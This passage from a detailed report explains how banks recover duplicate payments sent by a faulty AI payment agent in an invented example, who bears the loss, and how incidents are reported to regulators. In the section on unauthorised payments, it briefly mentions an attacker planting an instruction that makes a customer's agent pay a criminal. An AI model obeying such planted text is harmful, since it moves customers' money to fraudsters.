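A reversal can still fail. The receiving bank doesn't have to process it and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The reversal must also be for exactly the original amount, so if a recipient has only $149 left from a $150 duplicate, the bank may return the whole reversal. The sender can try again within the same five days, perhaps after the recipient's wages arrive, according to *Payments Pulse* (2021) from The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs US payment systems.

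After five days, the sending bank can still request a return for any reason. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes compliance with the request as optional, but the receiving bank must reply within ten banking days. Nacha postponed this reply requirement by six months in *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), and it took effect on 1 April 2025.

Reversing too many payments is also risky. If the agent's batch of 700 payments had already gone out, a hurried bank might have reversed all of them, including the 610 correct ones. Receiving banks could return those improper reversals, up to 60 days later if a consumer complained. Nacha treats a wilful or reckless violation involving at least 500 entries as egregious, and fines for the most serious class can reach $500,000 per occurrence.

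### Wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most wires between businesses and banks. Under New York's version, published by the New York State Senate, a sender can cancel a wire if the receiving bank gets notice in time to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, that bank must agree to the cancellation, unless a rule of the wire system allows it without the bank's agreement.

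Once the recipient's bank has accepted the wire, it can agree to cancel it only if the order was unauthorised or resulted from one of the sender mistakes listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*. These include duplicate payments and payments to someone who wasn't entitled to them. The recipient's bank may therefore agree to cancel the ten duplicate wires, or it may decline. The section sets no deadline for asking, but each hour gives the recipient more time to spend the money.

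On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, the sending bank asks for the money back in a standard message, and the recipient's bank uses another to refuse. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Format Frequently Asked Questions* also explains that the sender assigns each message a number and that Fedwire rejects a second message with the same number. This prevents a duplicate payment when a bank resends a message after a crash, but it wouldn't catch the payment agent's retries, which would go out as new messages with new numbers.

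Fedwire payments carry a second reference, meant to identify a payment from sender to recipient. Fedwire checks the reference's format but not whether another payment has already used it. Even if the bank derived the reference from the customer's order number, Fedwire would process two wires for the same order, so the bank has to reject the second one itself.

### Instant payments

The US has two main instant payment systems, the Federal Reserve's FedNow and The Clearing House's RTP. Both move money within seconds, and neither lets the sender pull it back.

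On RTP, the sending bank may request a return for any reason, and the receiving bank must normally answer within ten banking days. The receiving bank doesn't have to return the money, according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023). Once it has answered, the sending bank can't ask again about the same payment. The bank in the example should therefore include its evidence, such as the customer's single order and the references of both payments, in the first request.

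The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) advise banks to send a return request within 60 days of settlement, except in fraud cases, which have no such limit. They strongly recommend that the receiving bank reply by midnight on the next business day or, if it needs to investigate, decide within ten business days. The receiving bank may return all, part or none of the money. A recipient who has spent $60 of a $150 duplicate payment can return the other $90, whereas an ACH reversal doesn't allow partial returns.

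In Europe, a bank that sends an instant euro payment through SEPA Instant has ten banking days to recall it if it was a duplicate or was caused by a technical problem, and 13 months if it was fraudulent, according to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025). The recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking days. It normally needs its customer's agreement to return the money, though it can decide alone where the law or a contract with the customer permits. If the customer never replies, the bank must refuse the recall. A payer who typed the wrong account number or amount can make a separate request within 13 months, but only the recipient can agree to it. The Council's later revision of the 2025 rulebooks left these rules unchanged.

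### Agreeing before the mistake

A payment is more likely to be returned if the recipient or their bank agreed to returns before anything went wrong. *NPC AOS* (2025), from the Danish banking association Finans Danmark, sets out such an arrangement for instant payments in kroner, in effect since 22 April 2025. Banks that join it automatically return the full amount when the sending bank recalls a payment as a duplicate or technical error. They can refuse if they never received the payment, if they have already returned it or if the amounts don't match.

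France has a similar arrangement for non-instant SEPA transfers. *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS* (2025), from the French banking standards committee CFONB, lets a bank that has sent many duplicate transfers reverse them in bulk. Recipients can consent in advance through their account contracts. A reversal may still fail if the money is no longer in the recipient's account, and a recipient can dispute the debit afterwards.

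Both schemes cover mistakes by banks. A duplicate payment made by a bank's own agent would probably qualify, because the bank runs the agent and the customer ordered only one payment. If an outside agent orders the same payment twice with the customer's login, the sending bank has correctly carried out two orders. The customer must then use the ordinary recall rules, under which the recipient usually decides whether to return the money.

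### Cards

There are more ways to recover a card payment because it usually goes to a merchant, which has a contract with its own bank or card processor. Before a sale settles, often the same day, the merchant can void it. Afterwards, the merchant can issue a refund, which is a new payment back to the customer.

If the merchant won't help, the cardholder's bank can start a chargeback. The card network takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest the claim with evidence. Visa and Mastercard accept chargebacks only for listed reasons, including duplicate processing. The time limit is usually 90 to 120 days, depending on the network and reason.

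The rules on duplicate processing are better suited to a payment terminal that charges a card twice for one sale than to an agent that places two orders. If a customer's shopping agent misses a confirmation and buys a second $150 chair, the merchant has two valid orders and may have shipped both chairs, so it can reasonably contest a claim of duplicate processing. The customer will probably have to return one chair under the merchant's policy.

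| Method | Who may ask | Grounds | Time limit | Recipient's side must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH reversal | Sender or its bank | Duplicate; wrong recipient or amount; some wrong dates | Five banking days after settlement | No, but it can fail for lack of funds |
| ACH return request | Sending bank | Any | Reply due in 10 banking days | Yes |
| Wire cancellation after acceptance by the recipient's bank | Sender, through its bank | Unauthorised payment, duplicate, wrong recipient, excess amount | None in Article 4A | Yes |
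| FedNow return request | Sending bank | Error or fraud | 60 days, longer for fraud | Yes |
| RTP return request | Sending bank | Any | Reply due in 10 banking days, longer for fraud | Yes |
| SEPA Instant recall | Payer or its bank | Duplicate, technical error, fraud | 10 banking days, or 13 months for fraud | Usually |
| Card void or refund | Merchant, often at the customer's request | Any | Void before settlement; refund afterwards | Yes, the merchant decides |
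| Card chargeback | Cardholder's bank | Listed reasons | Usually 90 to 120 days | No, but the merchant can contest it |
| Ordinary stablecoin transfer | Payer, by asking the recipient | Any | None | Yes |

### Stablecoins and other blockchain payments

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Software can use stablecoins without a bank account, and Coinbase's x402 protocol, launched in 2025, lets agents pay for web services with them. Once the blockchain has confirmed a transfer, neither the payer nor any network operator can cancel it, whereas a stock exchange can cancel some clearly mistaken trades.

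A stablecoin's issuer may have more power to intervene. Tether and Circle, which issue the largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens at a given address, but they mainly do so in cases of crime or sanctions. An issuer can also correct its own mistakes while it still holds the tokens. In October 2025, Paxos accidentally created $300 trillion of PayPal's stablecoin, then destroyed it within about half an hour. But the payment agent's recipients would already hold their tokens, so the bank could only ask for them back.

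Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed a built-in way to reverse transfers in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), named after two common token formats on the Ethereum blockchain. Each transfer remains open to dispute for a few days:

1. The payer asks for a freeze and submits evidence.
2. A panel of judges, chosen in advance and acting through the token's software, decides whether the claim is plausible. If so, the software freezes the disputed tokens.
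3. Both sides present their case, and the judges either return the tokens to the payer or release them to the recipient.

If nobody files a dispute in time, the transfer becomes final.

Reversing a token payment is harder when the recipient has already spent the tokens. Suppose he received a duplicate payment of $150 and spent $100 of it at a shop. The software could freeze the remaining $50 in his account and trace the rest to the shop, which did nothing wrong. Merchants might then refuse tokens that are still open to dispute, or accept them only at a discount. The same difficulty arises in a bank's own ledger with cascading aborts, where undoing one transaction requires undoing others that depend on it.

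A simpler design would hold the tokens in a contract for an hour and let the payer cancel during that time. The recipient couldn't spend them until the hour was up, so no one would need to trace them. Merchants would have to wait, but they would know that any money they received was final.

### Citibank and Revlon

When a recipient refuses to return a wire, the sender may have to sue. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders. As the loan's administrative agent, Citibank passed on Revlon's payments. It sent the lenders nearly $900 million instead, mostly its own money. That was enough to repay the loan in full three years early.

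According to the trial judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), staff entered an interest payment in Citibank's loan software as a full repayment, intending to divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required entries in three fields, and staff completed only one. Three people approved the transaction, all believing that the principal would stay inside the bank.

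Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million.

Someone who receives money by mistake usually has to return it. Under a New York exception called discharge for value, a creditor may keep a mistaken payment that settles a debt if it didn't know of the mistake and didn't cause it. The state's highest court applied this exception to wires in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica* (1991), and Judge Jesse Furman relied on it when he ruled for the lenders in February 2021. The payments matched what Revlon owed to the cent, and he found that the lenders had reasonably believed that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had paid on purpose.

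The federal appeals court in New York overturned that ruling in September 2022. It held that the circumstances should have prompted the lenders to ask questions. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, nobody had given the required notice of early repayment, and the loan was trading at well under half its face value. The court also held that the exception protects only creditors who are entitled to the money when they receive it, and this debt wasn't due until 2023. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy while the appeal was pending, so Citibank couldn't count on recovering the money from it. The remaining lenders paid the money back more than two years after the mistake.

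The ruling also affects small payments. If the tenant in the example owes her landlord only this month's $150, he has no debt to set against the duplicate, and under the appeals court's reasoning he couldn't keep it towards next month's rent. If she is a month behind, he could argue that the second $150 paid her arrears and that he had no reason to suspect a mistake, and in New York he might win. A bank that asks for money back should therefore check whether the payer owed the recipient anything else.

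### Santander's Christmas payments

On 25 December 2021 a scheduling fault caused Santander UK to pay about £130 million twice. The bank repeated 75,000 payments, such as wages and payments to suppliers, that roughly 2,000 business customers had ordered. The duplicates averaged about £1,730 each and came from Santander's own funds, so the businesses lost nothing. The bank said it had quickly identified and corrected the fault.

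Getting the money back was harder, because many recipients banked elsewhere. Santander said it would work with other banks to recover the payments under an industry process for bank errors, and could also approach recipients directly. The Times reported that some of those banks were reluctant to reclaim money customers had already spent if that would push them into overdraft. In the UK, dishonestly keeping a mistaken credit can be a crime, but criminal liability doesn't return money that has already left the recipient's account.

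Santander's public statements gave no total for the amount recovered, so it is unclear from this case how many recipients return duplicates. Because Santander paid the duplicates from its own money, businesses could keep paying their staff and suppliers while it pursued the recipients, without waiting for the recipients' banks to reply.

### Recovering the 140 outside payments

The bank in the invented example caught the 90 ACH duplicates before they left. The other 50 had reached other banks.

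| Duplicates | Amount | What the bank does | Depends on the recipients' side agreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 batch payments | $13,500 | Removes them from the unsent batch | No |
| 40 instant payments | $6,000 | Sends return requests through FedNow or RTP | Yes |
| 10 wires | $1,500 | Asks the recipients' banks to cancel | Yes |

So $7,500 of the $21,000, or 36%, depends on other people's consent. If the batch had already gone out, the bank could have reversed the 90 payments without asking the recipients, though some reversals would probably have failed. If five recipients had already spent the money, the amount depending on consent would have risen to $8,250. If the agent had sent all 140 as instant payments, the full $21,000 would have depended on consent.

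As with the in-house transfers, the bank first checks for money that recipients have already returned.

The bank then refunds all 50 payers at once from its suspense account, regardless of what the law requires. If 40 of the 50 recipients agree to return the money, the bank recovers $6,000 and is still owed $1,500. It may have a good legal claim against the other ten, but suing each one over $150 would cost more than it would recover.

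### Limits and delays where there is no recall

How much money the bank could recover without anyone else's consent depended more on which payment system the agent used than on anything the bank did afterwards. Limits and delays are therefore most useful for instant payments, wires and stablecoins.

A delay works only if it is longer than the time the bank takes to notice a fault. During the incident, the agent sent one duplicate instant payment a minute and one duplicate wire every four minutes. If the bank had held each payment for ten minutes, it would still have been holding about 12 of the 50 duplicates at 09:40, worth roughly $1,900. If it had also reconciled every five minutes, it would have noticed the fault at 09:05 and could have stopped every duplicate before it left.

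The bank can hold only the instant payments that match the payer, recipient and amount of one sent earlier that day. All 50 duplicates would have matched. Other payments would still go through immediately, which matters especially when a customer is paying someone standing beside her. A customer who wants to pay the same person $150 twice can confirm the second payment in the app.

This check would not have stopped Citibank's payment, because the wires did not repeat an earlier payment. A large wire needs a value limit and approval from someone who has seen the total that will leave the bank. None of Citibank's three approvers noticed that the software was about to send something other than what they intended.

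The bank can also keep payments off these rails. If a customer asks on Monday to pay rent due on Friday, ordinary software can send the payment by ACH, so the agent doesn't have to choose the rail. If 30 of the 40 duplicated instant payments could have waited, the amount depending on consent would have fallen from $7,500 to $3,000. For outside agents, the bank can allow ACH payments up to a set amount and ask the customer to confirm any wire or instant payment herself.

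## Who bears the loss and what customers can demand

What a customer can demand depends largely on whether the payment was authorised, and by whom. In the invented example, the bank refunds every payer before it knows how much the recipients will return. US law would entitle most of those customers to a refund anyway, because the bank's own agent sent payments they had not ordered. If a customer's own agent had sent the same two payments with her login, the bank could probably refuse to refund the second.

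### When a payment is unauthorised

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation E covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts, including debit card purchases, ACH payments and instant payments. Under the regulation's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

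An exception to this definition matters for outside agents. If a consumer gives someone her card or password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exception to family members and co-workers who exceed their authority. For example, if a woman lets her son use her login to pay a $60 phone bill and he also sends $400 to a friend, she bears the $400 loss. A customer whose agent misreads her instructions and pays the wrong person is probably in the same position.

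The result isn't certain, because the exception refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If a company runs the agent on its own servers and holds the password, the company could be the person who received access. If the agent runs on the customer's laptop, a bank could argue that it is her tool and that she initiated the transfer herself. She would bear the loss either way, but the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for retail banks, still lists the point as unresolved.

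In an example from the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer shares her login with a company, and a hacker steals it from that company and uses it to send money. The CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised. The customer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, she loses at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days, with no cap after that. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

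A payment that the agent makes because an attacker planted an instruction falls between these cases. The bank can point out that the customer gave the agent access and the agent made the payment. The customer can answer that the attacker caused the transfer by fraud, had no authority and gave her nothing in return. The CFPB's examples don't settle the dispute, because the attacker never obtained her password.

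| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The bank's own agent pays twice | The bank |
| The customer's agent orders one payment and the bank sends it twice | The bank |
| The customer's agent orders the same payment twice | The customer |
| The customer's agent pays after she has told the bank to stop accepting its orders | The bank |
| A hacker steals her password from the agent's provider | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share |
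| A planted instruction makes her agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

### The US error procedure

The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* sets out what happens when a customer reports an error, such as an unauthorised transfer, an incorrect transfer or a bookkeeping mistake by the bank. A customer who complains that her rent went out twice has reported an error, but calling to check whether it has gone out doesn't count as reporting one.

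A mistake by the bank's own agent counts as an incorrect transfer, not an unauthorised one, because the definition of "unauthorised" excludes transfers that the bank initiates. This classification does not leave the customer worse off. Under the commentary, consumers have no liability for erroneous transfers by a bank's employees, and the same should apply to transfers by its software.

| Step | Time limit |
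|---|---|
| The customer reports the error by phone or in writing | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it |
| The bank decides whether there was an error | 10 business days after the report |
| If it needs longer, the bank gives provisional credit | Within the same 10 business days |
| The bank tells the customer about the credit | 2 business days after giving it |
| The bank finishes the longer investigation | 45 days after the report |
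| The bank corrects an error | 1 business day after finding it |
| The bank reports the result | 3 business days after finishing |

Provisional credit is money the bank returns while it is still investigating, and the customer can spend it during that time. If the customer whose rent went out twice calls on a Monday, the bank has until the Monday two weeks later to decide or to credit her $150, with interest if the account earns any. The 45-day limit on the investigation rises to 90 days for debit card purchases, transfers that began outside the US and accounts less than 30 days old. For those new accounts, the bank also has 20 business days to give the credit instead of 10.

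The bank may ask the customer to confirm a phone report in writing, but it has to start investigating before the letter arrives. If she doesn't send the letter within 10 business days, the bank still has to investigate but doesn't have to give her provisional credit.

A bank that finds no error can take back the provisional credit. It must explain its findings in writing and, for five business days after notifying the customer, pay cheques and pre-arranged transfers that the credit would have covered, without overdraft charges. Examiners have found banks breaking the rules on provisional credit by paying it late, leaving out interest or not paying it at all, according to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook.

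The procedure starts only when a customer reports an error. If the bank in the example finds the duplicates by reconciliation and corrects them the same morning, it avoids up to 240 separate cases, each with its own deadlines. If a customer has already called, the bank can credit her without investigating, but it must still report the result to her.

Correcting an error includes refunding any fees the bank charged because of it, such as the $30 fee in the example of the declined electricity bill. The rule doesn't mention a late fee from the electricity company, but the customer may be able to recover that under the bank's contract. Under its online agreement, Citi (2026) is liable for a customer's losses if it fails to complete a transfer on time or in the correct amount. Citi makes an exception if the account was short of money "through no fault of ours", but that would not apply if the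 bank's duplicate had emptied the account.

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses and generally doesn't cover wires, but Article 4A leads to much the same result for the ten duplicate wires. A bank that carries out one order twice can charge the customer only once, and has to seek the duplicate payment from the recipient.

### Refund rules in the UK, the EU and India

British and European customers usually get more time to complain and faster refunds. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a customer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud. If the bank carries out a payment wrongly, it must refund the money without undue delay and cover any charges and interest the error caused.

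A customer who gives her password to an agent may be worse off under UK and EU rules than in the US. She normally bears at most £35 or €50 of the loss from a stolen login, but she bears all of it if she was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials. A bank could argue that giving an agent the password was gross negligence, an argument that Regulation E rules out in the US.

Her position is better if the agent's company is a licensed payment initiation provider, a firm that PSD2 allows to order payments from a customer's account with her consent. If such a firm makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and then claims the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. She doesn't have to prove which of them was at fault. If the agent simply made a mistake, there would still be a question of whether her consent covered that payment.

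Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule doesn't cover payments that an agent sends to the wrong person by accident.

The EU is replacing PSD2's refund rules with a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on its main terms in November 2025, including refunds for customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. The regulation takes effect only after a transition period of well over a year, so PSD2's rules still governed refunds in December 2026.

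A Reserve Bank of India circular of September 2019 sets deadlines for refunding transactions that fail for reasons outside the customer's control, such as a time-out. If an instant transfer takes money from one account but doesn't reach the other, the bank must return it by the day after the transaction. After that, it owes the customer ₹100 (roughly a dollar) for each day of delay, so a customer whose transfer fails on Monday and is refunded on Friday receives ₹300 in compensation. If a cash machine debits the account but pays out nothing, the bank has five days to return the money. The bank must pay the compensation without waiting for a claim.

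This rule would help customers whose payments are stuck when a bank stops its agent, since they may not know that anything is wrong. It wouldn't help customers with duplicate payments, because those transactions succeeded.

### What the banks changed in autumn 2026

While US banks were blocking outside AI agents or limiting them to reading, several also rewrote their customer agreements. In November, Citi added a section cautioning customers against using third-party AI agents. Citi treats anything an agent does with a customer's credentials as authorised by the customer, including errors and actions that contradict the customer's instructions. If the credentials leak from the agent to someone else, that person's actions also count as authorised. Citi disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

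Citi's section is the most detailed of the published texts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises similar terms. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the changes at JPMorgan Chase, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* covers the other banks in the table.

| Bank | Position on outside agents | From |
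|---|---|---|
| Citi | The customer authorises everything the agent does | November 2026 |
| Wells Fargo | The bank may treat the agent's requests as the customer's own | 24 November 2026 |
| PNC | Agents may not make transactions unless the bank specifically permits it | December 2026 |
| JPMorgan Chase | The customer authorises everything the agent does | 1 January 2027 |
| Bank of America | Customers may be responsible for activity that results from sharing credentials | Warning already given |
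| Citizens | Customers could be responsible for what their agents do | Warning already given |
| Ally | Customers are responsible for what AI services they authorise do | Warning already given |

These terms extend to software a rule that already applied to people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which did not yet mention outside agents, treated transactions by a customer's human delegates as authorised even if the customer "did not want or intend" them, unless the law prohibited this.

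The banks have a reasonable argument about ordinary mistakes. According to National Law Review, an agent that logs in with a customer's password leaves no separate audit trail, so the bank can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the customer or the customer regrets a payment she ordered. A Citi spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing credentials, a statement repeated in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America believes a person should approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments agents authorise.

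Critics can also point to a commercial motive. According to The Paypers, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. If agents moved that money to wherever it earned most, and the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, the cost would be about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This gives the banks a reason to keep agents out altogether, but it explains the liability terms less well, because an agent that moved a customer's savings as she wished would cause no dispute.

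The investor David Sacks argued that most of the agents banks had detected were acting for customers who had shared their logins, and that this was not a cyberattack. He wants banks to support such agents through connections that customers can limit and revoke, as American Express does with Meta's Muse. But he called read-only access a sensible interim step and said full write access with the customer's own credentials carries a different category of risk, according to Blaze Media (2026). He and the banks therefore disagree more about how soon to offer these connections than about agents using customers' passwords.

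### What a contract cannot change

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, bars any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. The banks therefore can't use contracts to leave customers fully at fault even if someone hacks the agent, which is how TechRadar described the new terms. The CFPB's FAQs, which are guidance for banks and not rules, describe an attempt to waive these rights as a violation of the act.

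Banks might answer that their terms waive nothing and only record that the customer gave her agent authority. Under the FAQs, a consumer can give a third party actual authority. This argument is fairly strong when the agent misreads an instruction, because the customer did let it make payments, but weak when a criminal steals the password, because she never gave the criminal any authority. Citi's clause on leaked credentials therefore seems to conflict with the CFPB's example of the hacked company. Citi's clause on agents' mistakes has an exception for applicable law, but its clause on leaks does not.

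Citi's disclaimer of any duty to investigate has a similar problem. Under Regulation E, a bank must investigate promptly once a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, and the CFPB expects it to consider relevant information in its own records. In 2019 the CFPB found that one institution had broken this rule by rejecting disputes simply because the customer had dealt with the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every dispute involving an agent would risk the same finding.

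A customer can also end an agent's authority by notifying the bank. Deleting the agent's app may not be enough, because Regulation E requires the bank to receive the notice. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for these calls with scripts for recording the agent's name and provider, and with a way to change credentials and reset registered devices on request.

Many customers may never challenge the terms. Someone who reads that she is responsible for her agent's errors may not report a theft, and after 60 days she could lose her protection. She could claim from the agent's provider instead, but lawyers, bankers and consumer advocates at a symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would do so over small sums. Legal costs are high, and providers' terms usually require arbitration and rule out class actions.

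### Purchases on cards

Consumers make most purchases by card, and federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The card networks voluntarily reduce this to zero and add chargeback rights. But the limit doesn't apply if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether an agent has such authority. One Citibank card agreement makes cardholders pay for transactions by anyone they let use the account, even if they never meant to be responsible for those transactions. Some shops have taken the same position, including Target, which now classifies purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

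In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an industry first. It will protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error, but only "in the future", and the company had not published full terms by October. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to US credit cards and to agents that have registered with the company and use its developer kit. The agent must also send American Express a record of what the customer asked for, confirmed by the customer.

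The company published its method for making that record, called Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent submits the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum price, and she approves them.
2. The system generates an identifier and a digital token as proof of that approval.
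3. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential, which it uses at the checkout instead of the card number.
4. The system uses the identifier and the token to check the rest of the purchase against what she approved.

Suppose the customer approved only one $150 chair through this system, and her agent orders a second. The record proves the error, and the system might refuse the second order. If she asked for a "really nice" chair and dislikes the one that arrives, American Express may reject the claim, because nobody can verify what she meant. Even if her instructions were clear, she first has to try to return the chair to the shop. A bank can't impose that condition for a debit card error, because Regulation E requires it to investigate once she reports the error. American Express can impose it because its promise goes beyond what the law requires.

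Intent Intelligence had no live integrations in October. Visa and Mastercard are building their own tools for agent payments, called Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay. For now, a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing depends mainly on returns policies and chargebacks.

A customer may have less protection if her agent chooses how to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to prefer new payment systems, such as stablecoins, because they may cost less than cards, and federal protections may not apply to them. Banks have an interest in this argument because they earn fees from card payments, but a customer can still easily protect herself by telling her agent to pay only by card.

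## Telling customers and regulators

By early afternoon, the bank in the invented example has refunded the payers and asked other banks for the money it can't take back itself. Customers still see entries they can't explain. Some saw $150 leave their account and return two hours later, while some recipients saw it arrive and then disappear. The bank's regulators may know nothing about the fault. Customers mainly need to know whether their money is safe and whether they have to do anything, while regulators need to know how serious the fault is and whether other banks could have it too.

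### Reports to supervisors in the EU

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, payment firms and most other financial firms to report major incidents to their supervisor. For banks and payment firms, this includes any unplanned event that seriously harms payment services, even if there was no attack. An agent that pays people twice can therefore cause a reportable incident.

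The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires a licence. It must also either involve a malicious break-in or meet at least two of these thresholds:

- It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions by number or value.
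- It damages the bank's reputation, for example through press coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two hours.
- It has effects in at least two member states.
- It causes serious data losses.
- It costs the bank more than €100,000.

If the bank in the example were in the EU, it would be far below the first threshold, because its 240 duplicates are about 1% of a day's payments. But a few complaints from different customers would meet the second. The third is based on the time from when the fault began until the bank resolves it, so the bank would probably meet that too if it were still waiting on Tuesday morning for answers about ten wires. The $36,000 fault could then be a major incident.

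The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for three reports.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident | What happened, how the bank found out, which countries it affects, whether a backup plan is running |
| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | When it began, which processes and systems it affects, the effect on clients' money, temporary measures |
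| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root cause, when the bank fixed it, costs, money recovered |

Suppose the bank notices the fault at 09:40 on Monday. If staff classify it as major at 15:00, the initial report is due by 19:00. If they classify it at 08:00 on Tuesday, the report is due by 09:40, because the 24-hour limit expires first. Weekends don't extend a bank's deadlines for the first two reports.

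The initial report needs to give the incident's origin only if the bank knows it, so an unfinished investigation is not a reason to wait. But a bank that first classifies the incident as major after the 24-hour limit has passed has four hours from then to report, so slow classification can cause delay. Staff should therefore record when they considered each threshold and why they decided as they did.

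If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, DORA also requires the bank to tell them without undue delay once it becomes aware of the incident, and to explain what it has done to limit the harm. DORA sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but the bank can't wait until it has recovered every payment.

### The US 36-hour rule

The OCC's *12 CFR Part 53* requires national banks to notify the agency of certain computer-security incidents as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC apply the same deadline to the banks they supervise.

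The rule doesn't require an attack, but the incident must actually harm a system or its information. It must also have materially disrupted the bank, or be reasonably likely to. One test is whether the bank can still serve a material portion of its customers. Duplicate payments for 240 customers would probably not require a report. Stopping the agent without a fallback might, even if the original fault did not, because unpaid orders would pile up.

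A vendor must notify the bank as soon as possible if an incident materially disrupts its services to the bank for four hours or more, or is likely to. A vendor whose agent sent duplicates for 40 minutes might have no duty under this rule to report it. Duffus and May recommend a contract that requires prompt notice of any incident, which would cover this case. Before any incident occurs, the bank should choose who will report to the regulator, because the first deadlines fall while staff are still tracing payments.

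The 36-hour rule covers only notice to regulators and, from vendors, to banks. It doesn't require a bank to tell customers anything.

### The UK, Australia and the AI Act

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a payment firm to tell the FCA about a major operational or security incident without undue delay. If the incident may affect customers' financial interests, the firm must tell them too. The FCA's general principles also require firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. In December 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed a common scheme with initial, intermediate and final reports, much like DORA's. A UK bank should check which rules apply on the day of its incident.

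Australia has separate rules for reporting a breach and for repairing the harm. A licensed financial firm must report a significant breach to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) within 30 days of having reasonable grounds to believe it has occurred. A breach that causes customers material loss counts as significant. Since July 2025, the prudential regulator, APRA, has also required banks to report operational incidents within 72 hours if they are likely to have a material impact.

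In Regulatory Guide 277 (2022), ASIC expects a firm to identify the customers it has harmed and, where possible, to pay them without making them apply. The guide is not itself law, but it explains how ASIC expects firms to meet their legal duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

The EU's AI Act will require another report from companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Article 73 gives them at most 15 days to report a serious incident, such as serious harm to health or property or a breach of fundamental rights, and less time in the most severe cases. The duty depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU postponed in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

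A payment agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duplicates would not fall under Article 73 even then, though incidents with an agent that scores loan applicants would. Under Article 73, a bank that already reports incidents under equivalent EU rules will need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a lending agent.

| Rule | Who hears | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
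|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Supervisor, and clients whose money is affected | 4 and 24 hours for the first report; clients without undue delay | In force |
| US 36-hour rule | Federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | In force |
| UK Payment Services Regulations | FCA, and customers whose money may be affected | Without undue delay | In force, with a new reporting scheme planned |
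| Australian breach reporting | ASIC | 30 days | In force |
| APRA's operational risk standard | APRA | 72 hours | In force |
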